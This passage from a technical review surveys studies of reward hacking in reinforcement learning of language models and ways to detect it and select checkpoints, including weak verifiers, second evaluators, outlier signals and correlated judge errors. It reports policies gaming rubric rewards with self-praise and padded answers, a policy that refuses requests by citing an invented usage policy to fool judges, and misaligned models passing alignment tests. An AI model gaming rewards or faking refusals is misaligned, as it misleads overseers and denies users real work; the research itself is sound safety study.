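In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added known faults to a reward. A language model judged a 4B policy's answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The reward was the judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had some irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The judge's score alone served as the gold reward. In six of eight combinations of feature and dataset, the policy learned to collect the bonus, and the full reward kept rising while the judge's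 score stalled or fell.

In five of those six runs, the share of outputs with the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the onset. A developer waiting for a plateau would mistake this surge for progress, though the damage could be large. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations graded on criteria written by physicians, the starting model scored 42.8. Training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1, which was worse than not training at all.

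The onset ranged from step 68 to step 478, although the model, algorithm and bonus size were the same. Wang and colleagues define the onset by thresholds on the reward gap and on how common the feature is, so it may not coincide with the peak of the clean score. The policy tended to exploit a feature sooner if it had often accompanied good answers early in training. *SimHack* (2026) reports that the onset also shifts with the learning rate, the number of outputs per prompt and the curriculum, even from the same starting model, which is another reason to distrust a step budget taken from an earlier run.

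The log also contains the model's outputs. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that reads these outputs with their scores and looks for the onset of overoptimisation. Checking the outputs is sensible because self-praise, which can't be seen in an average reward, is easy to spot there.

### Fresh prompts, same reward

Another rule that takes little compute is to score each checkpoint on prompts the policy has not trained on, still using the training reward. *PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually clean example. It trains models to recognise implied meaning, for instance that someone who calls a town a chimney means it is dirty. The model writes its own questions and reference answers. A frozen copy of the original model then judges whether a new answer matches the reference, and counts it as correct if the probability of "yes" exceeds that of "no" by more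 than 0.8.

Their training saves a checkpoint at every step. To select one, they run the question generator again and draw 100 questions from each of six categories, discarding any that appear in the training data. Every checkpoint answers the same 600 questions once, without random sampling, and the same judge grades the answers. They choose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy, or the later one if there is an exact tie. Selection doesn't use any of the four benchmarks on which they report results, so it could not have favoured a checkpoint for doing well on them.

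This accuracy corresponds to $F$ in the sum given earlier for checkpoint 5, so it can reveal overfitting but not the judge's mistakes. Park and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with people's on 100 answers, and the two agreed on 80. People rejected 22% of the answers the judge accepted.

Fresh prompts also add less in a run that uses each prompt only once. The policy answers each prompt before the update that learns from it, so every logged reward in the first epoch already comes from a fresh prompt. Park and colleagues trained for four epochs, which gave overfitting time to build up. A fixed set of questions also makes checkpoints easier to compare, because they all answer the same ones, whereas the logged reward also varies with the difficulty of each batch.

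With 600 questions and an accuracy of around 80%, the standard error is about 1.6 points. A run of this length has up to about 90 checkpoints, many of them nearly identical, so the choice between neighbouring checkpoints will often depend on chance. This does little harm if they are equally good.

The rule of choosing the later step in a tie is harder to defend. Park and colleagues call the later step more conservative because it has absorbed more of the training signal. But if the judge has faults, more training also gives the model more opportunity to exploit them, so the earlier step would be the cautious choice.

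### A weak verifier and a strong one

A study of medical and scientific question answering shows how the training reward misleads when a language model computes it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt came with its own rubric. A verifier, itself a language model, decided whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was the share of the total weight that it credited:

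$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier considers it met and 0 otherwise.

Each domain had two training runs, one with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and one with a strong verifier (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics but took no part in training. On answers from the untrained policy, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong verifier agreed on 92% in both domains.

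To separate learning from exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the verifier credited at one evaluation but not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject. Under the weak verifier, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies of 14B and 32B parameters, trained on medicine with the weak verifier, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

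A high exploitation rate doesn't mean that the policy is getting worse. Even when the panel rejects half of the new credits, the other half may be real improvements. The medical run with the weak verifier shows this, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Step | Panel reward, weak verifier | HealthBench, weak verifier | HealthBench, strong verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
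| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

In all four main runs, the training reward was highest at the final checkpoint or one evaluation before it. This was a good guide to the best checkpoint under the strong verifier, where the panel's reward also happened to peak near the end, but a bad guide under the weak verifier. A developer could not tell which case applied from the shape of the reward curve alone.

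HealthBench scores, which come from neither the verifiers nor the panel, confirm that the policy got worse. When the policy was trained with the weak verifier, its score peaked at step 200 and had fallen by 0.015 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as losing a quarter of the gain since the start, but the scores they list give 19%.

Still, the best selection rule would have helped less than the better verifier. At step 450, the weak-verifier run trailed the strong-verifier run by 0.039 on HealthBench, and going back to step 200 would have recovered 0.015 of that. The strong verifier costs much more to run, so developers are tempted to use a weak one and hope to stop training in time.

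The types of error gave no warning either. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the cause of the verifier's error. In 36% of cases the answer met only part of a compound requirement, and in 35% the verifier credited something the answer did not state. In the rest, the verifier matched the wrong level of detail, for instance by accepting any text on the right topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions hardly changed between verifiers or during training. No new type of mistake appeared in the outputs when the panel's reward began to fall.

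### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that needs the rubrics but neither the verifier nor the panel. It compares how the policy answers when given the rubric with how it answers without it.

At each checkpoint, they put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 evaluation prompts. The same checkpoint then computes the probability of each answer twice, with the rubric in view and with only the prompt. Averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens of an answer gives $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ with the rubric and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ without it. The self-internalization gap is the mean difference over all 3,000 answers:

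$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{300 \cdot 10}\sum_{i,j}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{ij}) - \ell^{\text{cond}}(o_{ij})\right],$$

where $o_{ij}$ is the $j$-th answer to prompt $i$ from checkpoint $t$. (It has nothing to do with the selection gap.) The value is normally negative, because the answers come from the policy with the rubric in view and are less probable without it. If an answer averages −0.5 per token with the rubric and −0.8 without, the difference is −0.3. Each token is then, on a geometric average, 74% as probable without the rubric. The selection rule takes the checkpoint at which $\Delta$ is highest, meaning closest to zero.

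This could work because the policy writes much better answers when it can see the rubric. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel scored those answers between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while the policy's ordinary answers never scored above 0.38. The signal therefore measures how close the ordinary answers are to a set of good ones. The good answers become more probable while the policy learns to cover what a rubric would list, then less probable once it starts exploiting the verifier and shifts probability towards answers that only look right.

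In the four main runs, $\Delta$ and the panel's reward had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak verifiers, $\Delta$ peaked in mid-training and then levelled off or fell, while under the strong ones it kept rising to the end. Its peak was always within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because both curves climb steeply in the first half of training and that alone produces a high correlation. For example, suppose a made-up curve matches the panel's rewards for the medical run with the weak verifier up to step 250, then rises by 0.005 every 50 steps. Measured at 50-step intervals, its correlation with the panel's reward is 0.96, yet choosing the checkpoint where it peaks would mean choosing the last one. The positions of the peaks are stronger evidence because they depend on what happens late in the run.

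Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on the larger policies, again in medicine with the weak verifier. $\Delta$ and the panel's reward both peaked at step 250 for the 7B policy and at step 200 for the 14B policy. For the 32B policy, $\Delta$ peaked at step 325 and the panel's reward at step 400. Choosing by $\Delta$ lost at most 0.13% of panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when choosing by training reward. These figures seem to be percentage points, since the 7B policy's panel reward fell from 0.379 to 0.360.

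Step 400 was the 32B policy's final checkpoint, so keeping the last checkpoint would have beaten the new signal in that run. The losses are small partly because the curves are flat. In the 7B run, every checkpoint listed in the panel reward table between steps 200 and 400 was within 0.015 of the best, so a rule could pick any of them and lose little.

Two possible flaws in the measure did not show up. $\Delta$ would also rise if the answers written with the rubric got worse and came to resemble the ordinary ones, but the panel's scores for those answers stayed stable in both weak-verifier runs, which rules this out for those runs. Longer answers might also have closed the gap by filling up with predictable phrases, but $\Delta$ stalled in the weak-verifier runs, where answers grew most (by a factor of 4.1 in medicine, compared with 2.8 under the strong verifier).

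Neither check guarantees that the method would work elsewhere. If the policy can't solve a problem even when it sees the rubric, the method would have no good answers to compare with. A policy might also learn an exploit so thoroughly that it uses the exploit with or without the rubric, and $\Delta$ could then rise for the wrong reason.

All the policies come from the Qwen2.5 family, the tasks cover only two domains, and each configuration ran only once. The confidence intervals account for the choice of evaluation prompts but not for variation between training runs. Four main runs and two larger ones are enough evidence to make $\Delta$ worth trying, but not to establish a general rule.

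### When the rubric is at fault

All of these results are based on the panel's grades, and the panel also uses the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore had the same three models compare answers from the last checkpoint with answers from the starting model, with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't.

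On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall. The rubrics partly explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% depends on the absence of errors and other faults. The policy responded by lengthening its answers from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Longer answers satisfied more criteria but also contained more false claims.

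In all four main runs, the judges preferred the starting model to the last checkpoint on overall quality. The trained model's highest win rate was 37.6%, in science with the strong verifier. Yet under the strong verifiers, both $\Delta$ and the panel's reward favoured training nearly to the end. A signal can therefore come close to oracle selection on one test signal while choosing a checkpoint that does badly on another.

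The judges without a rubric are not neutral either, because their instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to score conciseness both count against long answers. On HealthBench prompts the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, so the size of the effect also depends on the prompts.

The panel members may also share some errors. On the untrained policy's answers, each agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. Compared with medical and science experts on a different set of answers, they scored only 79 to 81 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to passes and fails. The strong verifier scored 80 on the same test, about the same as the panel members, while the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The two comparisons use different answers and measures, so their results can't be subtracted, but the panel members agree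 with each other far more than with the experts, so their judgments should not be treated as independent.

### Reward on the most uncertain questions

The probabilities in the training log can also be used to choose which rewards to count. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, average the reward only over the questions the policy was least sure about. They reason that most checkpoints can handle routine questions, so rewards on the hard ones show which checkpoint has learned something that generalises.

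For an answer $a$ of $T$ tokens to question $s$, the uncertainty is the average negative log-probability per token:

$$u(a) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(a^t \mid a^{<t}, s).$$

The policy gives eight answers to each question during training, and the question's uncertainty is the mean of $u$ over the eight. To score a checkpoint $C$, the method takes all the questions from the steps just before it, keeps the most uncertain $p$ per cent, and averages their rewards:

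$$\text{Score}(C) = \frac{1}{|W_p(C)|}\sum_{s \in W_p(C)} R_s,$$

where $W_p(C)$ is the set of questions kept and $R_s$ is the mean reward of the eight answers to $s$. The checkpoint with the highest score wins. Everything in the formula is already in the log, so the method needs no further sampling. What counts as hard also changes as the policy improves, which is an advantage over fixed difficulty labels.

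Nguyen and colleagues tested this on three models of at most 1B parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3-0.6B and Falcon3-1B. They trained each on three sets of mathematics problems with three random seeds, and each run produced ten checkpoints. Four benchmarks served as test signals. Counting near-ties as wins, their method came first in 20 of 36 comparisons. Averaging the accuracies they report over the nine combinations of model and training set gives a more sober picture:

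| Benchmark | Uncertainty-guided | Last checkpoint | Highest training reward | Highest validation reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 39.1% | 37.6% | 38.3% | 38.2% |
| Minerva Math | 6.7% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 6.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 10.5% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| AMC 2023 | 23.1% | 20.4% | 19.6% | 19.8% |

The largest gain is on AMC 2023, which has so few problems that each is worth at least two percentage points. Scores there often vary as much between seeds as between methods. Qwen2.5-0.5B trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scored 7.5% (standard deviation 6.1) with the new method and 6.7% (standard deviation 2.9) with the last checkpoint.

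The second-largest gain is on MATH-500, which Nguyen and colleagues used to choose $p$ for each pair of model and training set, so the method had some access to that test signal. On the two remaining benchmarks, its average lead over the last checkpoint is about 0.2 points.

The score must also be noisy, because with eight questions per step and a window of 100 steps, setting $p = 3$ leaves only 24 questions. Nguyen and colleagues report that a window of ten steps does about as well for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model for which they chose $p = 3$ on GSM8K. That window would leave two or three questions. If so few questions do nearly as well as 24, the choice between these checkpoints may matter little, or much of the score's apparent success may be luck.

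Selecting by validation reward applies the fresh-prompt rule to answers that a program can check, and it did no better overall than keeping the last checkpoint. Because the rewards in these experiments checked answers directly, the results provide little evidence about a policy that exploits a faulty reward model. The uncertainty filter might help if such a policy became confident in its exploit, since answers that use the exploit would then be excluded from the average. If the policy stayed unsure, those answers would remain and raise the score.

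### Outliers inside the reward model

A reward model represents each output as a long vector before reducing it to a single number, and the vector holds much more information. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for signs of exploitation in this vector.

InfoRM changes how the reward model learns. The model must pass everything through a narrow layer of 128 or 256 numbers, and training penalises any information in that layer that doesn't help to predict people's preferences. In the space defined by these numbers, outputs from the supervised model, where reinforcement learning starts, form a compact cluster, and outputs that exploit the reward tend to lie far outside it.

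The test for outliers takes four steps. The reward model computes the vector $s$ for a set of outputs from the starting policy and for a set from the current one. The starting policy's vectors give a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and each current output then has a squared distance

$$d^2 = (s - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu),$$

which counts a deviation more heavily in directions where the starting outputs vary little. If the starting vectors follow a normal distribution, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the vector has dimensions. An output counts as an outlier if a distance as large as its own would have a probability below 1%. With 128 dimensions, $d^2$ averages 128 and the cut-off is about 168. The share of outliers among the current outputs is the signal. It should be about 1% at the start.

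In training runs with an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first, then rose sharply. Most of the outputs that GPT-4 separately flagged as repetitive, overcautious or off topic were also outliers. The pattern held across four models of 7B or 8B parameters and 15 datasets. However, GPT-4 looked only for those three known faults, so the comparison can't show whether the outlier test would detect an unfamiliar exploit.

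Like a KL budget, the outlier share measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, but it measures this in InfoRM's narrow layer. A change in wording that has nothing to do with people's preferences adds to the KL divergence but ideally does not affect that layer, so the outlier share should allow the policy to move farther in harmless directions. A policy that became much better than the starting model could still look like an outlier, although Miao and colleagues found that outputs without the three faults mostly stayed inside the cloud.

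The method also depends on the special reward model. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's vectors did not reliably correspond to exploitation, so a developer can't simply apply the test to an existing reward model.

Miao and colleagues trained a Llama2-7B policy against an ordinary reward model and used the outlier share to decide when to stop training early. On both datasets they tried, with GPT-4 as the judge, the early-stopped policy beat the starting model more often than did a policy from the full run or one trained with a KL penalty.

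They do not state what share of outliers, or what rise in it, should end training. A developer would have to calibrate that threshold on earlier runs, as with a KL budget, before using this signal to select a checkpoint. InfoRM was not used to compute the reward in this trial, so it was much like a second evaluator, although it was trained on the same kind of preference data as the reward model it monitored.

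## A second evaluator kept out of training

A second evaluator is not part of the training reward, so training does not push the policy towards outputs that this evaluator overrates. That protection is lost where the evaluator makes the same errors as the training reward, because a policy that exploits one then exploits the other too.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, gives a clean example. Small language models trained with GRPO on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, and the reward was another language model's verdict on whether a solution was correct. This judge saw the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. On 200 held-out problems, a program also compared the final answers with the known ones. For the 0.5B policy, the two measures moved as follows over 150 steps:

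| Training judge | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

A developer who used the training judge to score solutions to fresh problems would have seen steady progress in every row. The program makes a good second evaluator because it checks only the final number, so fluent writing does not raise the score of a wrong solution.

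Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy never rose more than 0.037 above its starting value, about one standard error. The starting model was thus about as good as any checkpoint, so a selection rule should include it among the candidates. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the 1.5B policy gained 0.054, so the judges caused that policy's lack of improvement. The 0.5B policy had no detectable gain even when rewarded for correct answers, so only the drops in accuracy shown in the table are evidence against its judges.

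The main reason to use the better scorer for selection rather than training is that selection needs fewer scores. These runs needed 64 scores per step, or 9,600 over 150 steps, while scoring ten checkpoints on 200 problems takes 2,000. Longer runs widen the difference. A developer who can run the better scorer throughout training should probably do so, because accuracy held up best under the most accurate judge, and in the rubric study described earlier a stronger verifier helped more than choosing the best stopping point.

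### How different the errors must be

Suppose the second evaluator's score is $S = U + \rho e$, where $U$ is the test signal, $e$ is the amount by which the training reward overstates it, and $\rho$ is the share of that error also present in the second evaluator's score. In the earlier example with five checkpoints, $e$ was 0.03, 0.03, 0.06, 0.14 and 0.28. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest $S$ then gives checkpoint 3, the best one, if $\rho$ is below 0.375. If $\rho$ is between 0.375 and 0.786, it gives checkpoint 4, whose test signal is 0.03 below the best. If $\rho$ is higher still, it gives the last checkpoint, which is 0.14 below the best.

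The reinforcement learning law of Gao and colleagues is less forgiving. Suppose the proxy reward rises in a straight line, $\alpha d$, where $d$ is again the square root of the KL divergence. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found roughly such a line for much of their training. Subtracting the gold reward leaves an error of $\beta d \ln d$, so the second evaluator's score is

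$$S(d) = d\,\big(\alpha - (1-\rho)\,\beta \ln d\big).$$

This has the same form as the gold reward, with a smaller $\beta$, and so it peaks later. The ratio of its peak distance to the best one is

$$k = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right),$$

and the share of the gain kept is $k(1-\ln k)$, as before. With $\alpha/\beta = 3$, the values are:

| Share of the error repeated | Stopping distance, relative to the best | Gain kept |
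| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 1.17 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 1.40 | 93% |
| 0.2 | 2.12 | 53% |
| 0.25 | 2.72 | 0% |

Selecting with an evaluator that repeats a quarter of the error therefore loses the entire gain, provided the run goes on long enough. The gold reward falls slowly just past its peak while the error keeps growing, so even a small share of the error can hide the fall. The formula may exaggerate this effect, but it suggests that "somewhat different" errors are not always different enough. A developer without the test signal also cannot measure $\rho$ directly.

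### Two reward models from one dataset

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic made an early attempt to detect overoptimisation with a second reward model. They thought having people compare snapshots of the policy was more rigorous, but it was slow and expensive, so they split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained the policy against one reward model and used the other to score its progress. The two models' scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores than the other.

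They repeated this for seven policy sizes between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, and scored each policy with a second model of each size. In one set of runs the training reward model always had 52 billion parameters, and in the other it matched the policy in size. Larger reward models were more robust.

A split of this kind exposes errors that come from the particular comparisons in one half, but not errors common to both. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive for this reason, since both halves came from the same crowdworkers and mostly contained outputs of 52B models. Their reward models shared at least one weakness. One answer to a question about how the United States elects its president admitted not knowing. Another claimed to have searched the web and gave a polished account with the wrong number of electors, and the reward models scored it much higher.

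For its final models, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to compare snapshots. The reward model's scores during training substantially overestimated the crowdworkers' ratings. Much of the difference arose because the reward model had scored single replies to existing conversations, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies.

A new evaluator does not solve this problem by itself. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, which compares exploitation through weights, selection and prompts, points out that the new evaluator may be run on the same inputs as the old one. Any differences between those inputs and real use would then remain.

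Bai and colleagues used the split to diagnose runs, but it is easy to turn into a selection rule by training on one reward model and keeping the checkpoint that scores highest on the other. After the two scores start to diverge, the second may keep rising more slowly for a while, so divergence alone is not a reason to stop.

A drawback of the rule is that each reward model trains on only half of the data, and Gao and colleagues found that more preference data reduces overoptimisation. A fair trial would take a fixed number of labels, all from a gold reward model, and compare the rule with a policy that trains on all the labels and stops at a KL budget. The second model might also do better with harder or deliberately altered examples than with a random half, since its errors would then differ more from those of the first.

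A later split-data experiment used best-of-n sampling instead of reinforcement learning. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) trained two reward models on separate parts of each dataset, chose outputs with one and scored them with the other. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the two models' scores stayed close until $n$ was large. On SHP, a set of Reddit preferences, they diverged at about four responses per prompt, a KL divergence of only 0.64 nats from the original policy. Both models scored outputs on the same list of features, so they may have agreed on the dialogue data because they were both right or because they made the same errors.

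### Evaluators that repeat each other's mistakes

A developer might expect more independence from models built by different companies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. The ten carried about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges, which matches the standard formula for averages of equally correlated measurements:

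$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5.$$

By the same formula, however many judges with this correlation were added, together they would be equivalent to at most $1/0.21$, or about 4.8, independent judges. When Hossain and colleagues allowed for shared errors, significant differences disappeared in up to 28% of their comparisons between systems.

The correlation was higher among accurate frontier models, even across companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions, where accurate models, and models with the same developer or architecture, more often chose the same wrong answer. A stronger second evaluator makes fewer mistakes, but if the reward also comes from a strong model, the two may share a larger fraction of the mistakes that remain. Using a different kind of judge does not guarantee different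 mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

These correlations describe fixed sets of outputs. Reinforcement learning searches for outputs that the reward overrates, so how well selection works depends on whether the second evaluator overrates the same outputs. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, labelled outputs to train smaller judges of 1.7B to 14B parameters. The small judges then supplied the reward for training a policy, and gpt-oss-120b scored the policy's outputs.

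When the small judges gave a score directly, the training reward rose while the large model's score eventually fell, so a developer choosing by the large model would have noticed the problem. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, both scores rose because the trained model had found a trick that worked on both evaluators. It refused the request, citing a usage policy it had invented to fit, and then declared the refusal appropriate. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which took no part in the training. On the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, GPT-4.1 preferred the output of one such model to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

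Selecting by either large model's scores would have favoured these checkpoints, although anyone who read a few of the outputs could have rejected them. The reasoning judges had learned from the written reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, so the second evaluator had in effect taught the first. Liu and colleagues found this training essential to the checkpoints' high scores under gpt-oss-120b. GPT-4.1 had not taught the judges, but it comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b.

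Before the policies were trained, the direct and reasoning judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a similar degree on ordinary outputs, so this agreement is a poor predictor of which exploits will transfer.

A different type of measure may help more than another judge. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a revised prompt that raised a judge's pass rate for written explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary. Precision in identifying actual defects did not change, which showed that the higher pass rate was misleading. The same review describes test items with deliberately wrong reference answers. A model that gives the reference answer to such an item may have gained access to the answer key, so a pass is a reason to investigate. A developer can use these items to reject a checkpoint but should not count them towards its quality score.

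### Rejecting a model or training against the test

A test that is good enough to reject models can stop being useful for that if it is also put into the training reward. This follows from an argument about AI alignment, in which a model is aligned if it really has the aims its developers intend.

Suppose developers have a list of training ideas, of which 10% produce an aligned model. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to game, because a small change in the weights turns a misaligned model that fails into a misaligned one that passes.

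If the developers add the test to the reward, training will probably find that small change. Almost every model then passes, and the share of aligned models may still be 10%. Alternatively, they can test only finished models, discard any that fail and try another idea from the list. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%.$$

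Only 18% of models pass, so the developers need 5.6 complete runs on average. The benefit also shrinks quickly with a weaker test and fewer good ideas. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models pass only twice as often as misaligned ones, the result is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 2}{0.01 \times 2 + 0.99 \times 1} \approx 2\%.$$

A reply to this argument accepts the arithmetic but denies that holding the test back is always best. In terms of odds,

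$$\text{odds after passing} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})} \times \text{odds before the test}.$$

Training on the test usually lowers the first factor, but it can raise the second by producing more aligned models. In the example, the first factor is 9 and the odds before the test are 1 to 9, so 50% of the passing models are aligned. If training on the test cut the first factor to 2 but raised the share of aligned models before the test from 10% to 40%, then 57% of the passing models would be aligned. If that share stayed at 10%, only 18% of the passing models would be aligned.

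A weak model early in training may be unable to game a test that a stronger model could pass by deceit. Training on the test at that stage might steer the model toward good behaviour, even if the test is worthless as a final check.

The number of runs a developer can afford also limits the first strategy. A developer who can pay for only one cannot discard it and start again, so the first attempt's chance of success is what matters. With more runs, failures also provide evidence about which ideas to drop, but retrying at random makes no use of it.

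### Checkpoints are not independent attempts

The 50% figure assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that they all work and a 90% chance that none does, and that the test errs independently each time. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first model fails and the second passes, the second has a 10% chance of being aligned. If two models fail and the third passes, the third has a 1.2% chance, because the failures have made it likely that no idea works.

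Checkpoints from one run are closer to this second case because they share a reward, a dataset and most of their updates. If the policy learns to exploit the second evaluator at step 200, the checkpoints at steps 250 and 300 will probably exploit it too, so ten passes in a row are much weaker evidence than ten passes from separate runs. A lone pass among several failing neighbours is suspicious. Unlike separate attempts, checkpoints are ordered, so a developer who discovers the exploit can go back to step 150, before the policy learned it.

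The argument also assumes that the developer accepts any model that passes. Most selection rules instead take the highest score, which puts more pressure on the evaluator. A numerical example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* can illustrate the difference. It concerns five possible outputs, but one can equally read them as five types of candidate model:

| Type | How common | True quality | Evaluator's score |
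| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

A single random candidate has an average true quality of 0.31. Taking the highest-scoring of eight candidates raises this to 0.68, but taking the highest-scoring of 100 lowers it to 0.29. With that many candidates, the rare types d and e usually turn up, and they score higher than type c.

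Accepting the first candidate that scores at least 0.80 gives an average true quality of 0.79, however many candidates the developer has to draw, because most candidates above that threshold are type c. At a threshold of 0.90, only types d and e pass, and the average true quality is 0.36. A threshold therefore helps only if it is low enough to admit plenty of good candidates, and to set it the developer must know something about how scores relate to quality.

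*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between updating the policy and updating the reward model, and uses a threshold on the policy's validation win rate to decide when to stop. The threshold was set at 60% after the policy reached a win rate of 63.5% in the first round. It ended training in the fourth round, so the policy from the third round was kept. One run is little evidence for choosing exactly 60%.

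Choosing among ten checkpoints optimises against an evaluator far less than training on it for thousands of updates. Under any selection rule, the chance of keeping a faulty checkpoint is at most ten times the chance of picking one at random. This limit is useful when faulty checkpoints are rare, but in an overoptimised run half of them may be faulty, and the limit then exceeds 100% and rules nothing out. Training on the reward has already produced the faulty checkpoints, so one can be kept if the second evaluator merely fails to detect the fault. Comparing many checkpoints also makes random scoring errors more likely to determine which one is chosen.

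If the same second evaluator guides one run after another, a good score from it also gradually becomes weaker evidence that the latest model is good. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* warns that information from an evaluation set reaches the model through checkpoint selection and analysts' decisions, even if the developer sees only overall scores. The review recommends a final evaluation set that has not been used for any of these choices.

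### Stopping after repeated falls

A developer can also track the second evaluator's score during training, rather than after the run, and stop when it keeps falling. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, tested such a rule in a simulated computing cluster, without training any real models. The rule ends a job after $k$ consecutive falls in the evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. Any rise resets the count, even if the score remains below its peak, so the rule can miss a slow, uneven decline. The patience rule described earlier would end such a run because it had produced no new best score.

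In the main simulation, four-fifths of the 200 jobs were reinforcement learning from human feedback. About 60% of these followed an overoptimisation curve, with an evaluation score that peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the others, the score rose to the end apart from noise. The rule did not know which jobs were which. With an evaluation after every 15% of training and $k = 2$, it compared with two simpler rules as follows:

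| Rule | Overoptimised jobs stopped | Stopped jobs that were overoptimised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two consecutive falls | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| Plateau in the training loss | 38.3% | 57.0% |
| Always stop at 65% of the run | 100% | 57.1% |

The last two rules did no better than chance at identifying the overoptimised jobs. The loss-plateau rule could not have done better, because the simulated loss levels off at the same stage in both kinds of job.

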